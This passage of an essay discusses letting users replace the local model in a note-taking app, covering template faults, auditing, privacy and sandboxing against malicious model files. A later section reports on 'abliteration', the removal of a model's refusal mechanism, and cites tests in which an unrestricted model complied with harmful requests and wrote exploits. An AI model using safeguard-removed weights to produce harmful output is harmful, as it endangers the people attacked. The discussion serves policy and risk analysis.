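mistral.rs' *Chat templates*, the guide to another runtime, lists typical signs of a wrong template. The output reads well but is worse than expected, markers appear in the text, and the model ignores the system prompt or treats it as the user's words. Someone who saw only the summary could easily blame the quantization and delete a perfectly good file.

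The log makes the fault easier to find. The matching hash rules out a damaged or substituted file. Ollama returns the number of input tokens with each reply, and for this note it is about 8, when the instruction and markers should bring it to roughly 30. The user can then retrieve the model's template from Ollama and see that it contains no markers.

The user repairs it by supplying Qwen's template or switching to a version of Ollama that can use the one inside the GGUF file. The app then runs its ten test notes again. If the summaries are still bad, the user goes back to the recommended model without losing anything.

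The test has to go through the app. In *Lmstudio Prompt Template override not available in Server Mode*, an LM Studio user reported that a corrected template for a Qwen model worked in the program's chat window but not when LM Studio served the model to other programs. Good answers in the chat window would not have shown that another app's summaries would be good. LM Studio's *Prompt Template* says most users don't need to change the template, which is true as long as the file contains a good one.

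### Should users be free to replace the model?

Users may have good reasons to choose a model the vendor hasn't tested. Someone who takes notes in Welsh, for example, could know of a better model for Welsh than the vendor does. The vendor can still reasonably object that it tested one model and can't answer for thousands. Mozilla checks how candidate models for Smart Window handle browsing tasks and harmful content before it offers them, and a model the user chooses skips those checks. Clearly labeling the model as untested and letting the user switch back quickly address most of the risk.

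A more practical objection is that a small company could spend days on support complaints about models it has never seen. It can decline to support them and make "Does it also happen with the recommended model?" the first question in its help pages. The log also helps, since it records which model file produced the bad summary. These steps won't solve the problem completely, because some users will change a setting, forget about it and write an angry review.

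Users often want a choice of model for privacy, but that choice can either protect or weaken it. If the vendor later moves its summaries to a server, a user who can connect a local runtime can keep their notes on their own computer. The same setting can also send notes to a new outside service. Firefox's custom option, for example, also accepts OpenRouter, an online service, and someone following a tutorial might not realise that using it sends their data off their computer. The app should ask for confirmation before it sends notes to any address outside the user's computer.

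Being able to replace the model also makes independent checks much more useful. An auditor can load Qwen's 16-bit weights, a rebuilt file or another converter's version into the real app and compare the summaries under identical conditions. If the app accepts only the maker's file, the auditor has to imitate the app's prompts and settings elsewhere. Few users will run these comparisons, but if one of them reports a fault, it can be fixed for everybody.

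Being able to import a model matters most if the vendor closes down. Nobody would then sign new manifests, so once the last one expired, users could no longer install a model on a new laptop. An import button that works from the first release is a better guarantee than a promise to unlock the app in a final update, because a bankrupt company may have nobody left to write that update.

Malicious files are a more serious concern, because an import button lets attackers reach users who wouldn't run a strange program but would try a "better" model. The most effective defence is to limit what any model can do, including the recommended one. Firefox runs its models in a separate process with only the privileges they need, so a fault in the runtime doesn't immediately expose the rest of the browser. The note-taking app can do the same, with the operating system blocking the model's access to the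 network and other files. The app can also keep the original note next to the summary and never let a summary overwrite it.

Even so, a malicious model file could leave a deadline out of every summary, and the user might not check. That risk is tolerable in a note-taking app for people who knowingly choose it. If the same app could send email or make payments, the maker would have a much stronger reason to allow only tested models.

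**Models with safety training removed** raise a different problem, because users may want the behavior that vendors fear. Most chat models learn to refuse some harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. People now remove that part, which is called abliteration, and publish the resulting models. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker.

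Opinions differ on how dangerous models with their safeguards removed are. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks it matters that anyone can now download a model with them already removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, says it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Arditi told Stokel-Walker about feeling torn.

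There is evidence that removing a capable model's restrictions makes it more dangerous. Anthropic found that the large open-weight model GLM-5.3, with its restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In a separate test, it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. A four-billion-parameter model that fits on an ordinary laptop is much less capable, so these results are weak evidence of what it could do.

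Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems or generate malicious code, but removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself show that it was designed for either purpose. Hugging Face removed an Audnai model marketed for cyberattacks but left up the publisher's other "unrestricted" models. An app vendor has the same difficulty judging a model's purpose, and has less information. It can't rely on the name, which anyone can change, or on the hash, which changes if someone quantizes the same model differently.

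A vendor that wants to keep such models out therefore has to accept only files on its own list, which also shuts out the Welsh speaker and the auditor. This would achieve little, because anyone who wants harmful answers can open the same file in LM Studio and ask for them directly instead of disguising the questions as notes. Some users also have innocent reasons for wanting fewer refusals, such as summarising a crime novelist's research or a lawyer's notes on an assault case.

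The maker of a general note-taking app can leave these models out of its recommendations and still let adults load them. Schools and employers whose staff handle patients' records have different duties. For them, the app can include an administrator setting that accepts only the files recommended in the manifest, and leave it off for everyone else.
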